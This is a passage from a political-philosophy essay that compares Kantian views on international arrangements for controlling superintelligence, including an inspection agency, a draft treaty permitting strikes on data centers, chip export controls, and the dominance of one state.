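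The agency would have inspectors but no army, so only its members could enforce its decisions. If North were the strongest member, it would be hard to make it obey. Restricting the supply of chips could partly solve this problem. Miotti (2026) notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips. If a verdict went against North, Dutch customs officers could block exports of new machines to North. They would then have the double role that Georges Scelle described, as national officials who also carry out international law. But North's existing data centers would keep running, and a state that made its own chips would be less affected.

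### A coalition that compels outsiders

West has stayed outside every arrangement so far. Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that treaty members deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. The draft superintelligence treaty goes much further. Members would deny non-members AI chips, and if there were "credible evidence" that anyone was about to develop superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military attacks on data centers. The acting state would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory or change the regime. The council would review the action only after it had begun.

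These clauses would force West to stop, but not to join. Kleingeld's ban on coercion covers forcing a people into a federation, so it does not settle whether others may destroy a data center that endangers them. She could allow this as defence if the danger were real. So could Ripstein, who would also insist that the attack make later peace possible. Byrd and Hruschka could go further and let the coalition force West to accept the agency, as long as the coalition's members also had to obey it.

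Kant's definition of an unjust enemy might also cover West, since peace would hardly be possible if every state let anyone build superintelligence on its territory and accepted no judge. Like Kant, the drafters protect such a state's territory. But Kant also lets the victors introduce a less warlike constitution, which the drafters' ban on regime change seems to rule out.

The member that attacks is the first to decide whether its evidence is credible. Suppose North bombs a data center in West that was only modelling the weather. The other members have promised not to retaliate, but West, which is not a member, has made no such promise, and its allies outside the treaty may retaliate on its behalf. West could not take its case to the council, because only members may start a dispute about the misuse of protective actions. The council would still review the bombing, but West would have no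 right to speak.

The drafters could repair some of this by letting outsiders bring complaints and by requiring a verdict before an attack unless there was no time to get one. There would usually be time for a hearing about a large data center, because building one takes many months and is visible from space. There might not be time if an AI system had already escaped.

Miotti's measures are easier to justify. The members may refuse to sell West chips, just as they may close their own markets to it, but preventing an outside country from selling chips to West would be closer to a blockade.

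### The dominance of one state

North could instead keep its lead and hope to make everyone safe by being first. Bessent said in November that American laboratories need to maintain their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. If superintelligence did give its owner power over every army, winning the race would turn North's lead into dominance. North would then make the rules, judge disputes and enforce its judgments. South and West would come under its power without agreeing to it and would have no way to leave.

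All three readings rule out this outcome, and here their reasons are nearly the same. Even if North governed well, the other peoples would be subject to its choice. Ripstein would call that unilateral choice, Byrd and Hruschka would find no united will behind North's laws, and Kleingeld would see in it the universal monarchy that Kant condemned.

Someone who expects the AI race to kill everyone might still prefer a tyrant, as Carson did when he feared nuclear war. Kant judged universal monarchy worse than ordinary war, not worse than extinction, so his judgment does not settle this case. But he also expected a world despotism to lose control and collapse into anarchy. A ruler with superintelligence might never lose control, which would make the despotism worse than the one Kant feared.

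### The arrangements compared

The verdicts in the last three columns are inferences.

| Arrangement | Who makes rules, judges and enforces | How states enter and leave | Kleingeld | Byrd and Hruschka | Ripstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | Each state, for itself | Enter by owning a feared data center, leave by giving it up | State of nature | State of nature, unless the aim is a common court | State of nature |
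| Standing forums | Nobody | Freely | Preparation for a league | All rights still provisional | No verdicts |
| Treaty with inspections | Parties make rules, inspectors report, each party responds | Ratify, leave on notice | A good first step | A stage on the way | Needs a judge |
| Court | Parties make rules, judges decide, states act on verdicts | Give or withdraw consent | Useful part of a league | Incomplete | Closest to what right requires |
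| Agency | Council and conference make rules, council judges, members enforce | Ratify, leave after surrendering chips | Close to the goal, if peoples join freely | Closest to the goal, if its powers are separate | More than states need |
| Coalition against outsiders | Members, for everyone | Outsiders have no choice | Defence only | May compel entry if it obeys the same court | Defence only |
| Dominance of one state | The winner | No choice, no exit | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

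### Too weak or too strong

The objections to a league and to a world authority are both partly right. A league may be too slow and weak to control AI, while an authority strong enough to control it may become a despot.

The objection that a league is too slow applies to making rules by consensus, and much less to judging disputes. In 2022 the International Court of Justice took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but it could not enforce the order, and Russia ignored it. A league can also act faster if its members let a small body adjust the rules, as the draft treaty does, but they then have to trust that body.

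Weak enforcement is a more serious problem for AI than it was for Kant's league. Kant expected states to learn from the devastation of war what reason had not taught them, which assumes that they survive it. If the league failed, states could recover from an ordinary war, but perhaps not from an uncontrollable superintelligence built by one of them. Kleingeld's two stages therefore fit AI badly if the first lasts for centuries. This is a reason to adopt enforceable rules quickly, but it does not by itself give the strongest state the authority to write them.

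The draft treaty also gives concrete grounds for fearing despotism. States would forbid anyone to publish or teach research that the agency had banned, and the agency could monitor where AI researchers live and work. A ban on publishing training methods need not restrict the freedom to criticise rulers in print, which Kant relied on to protect the people's rights. But an agency that decides which research counts as dangerous could easily include its critics' work.

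How intrusive an agency has to be depends largely on its computing limit. If it watched only the very largest data centers, it would have few sites to inspect, and Kant's worry that laws weaken over great distances would hardly apply. The draft's limit of 16 chips would take inspectors into universities and ordinary companies. Miotti warns that within a few years better algorithms and hardware could make superintelligence possible with far fewer resources, perhaps too few to monitor. An agency founded then would have to search everywhere. Delay therefore strengthens the despotism objection, which gives anyone who takes it seriously a reason to want a small agency soon.

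A compromise for the near future would be a treaty that states join freely, with inspectors, a separate court, and members who act against one another only after a verdict. Kleingeld and Ripstein could both support it, though Ripstein would want it to rely mainly on the court. Byrd and Hruschka could accept it as a stage, but they would let the members force West to join. For the others, West could stay out as long as its data centers did not endanger anyone, and the members would have to offer it a hearing before deciding that the data centers were a danger.
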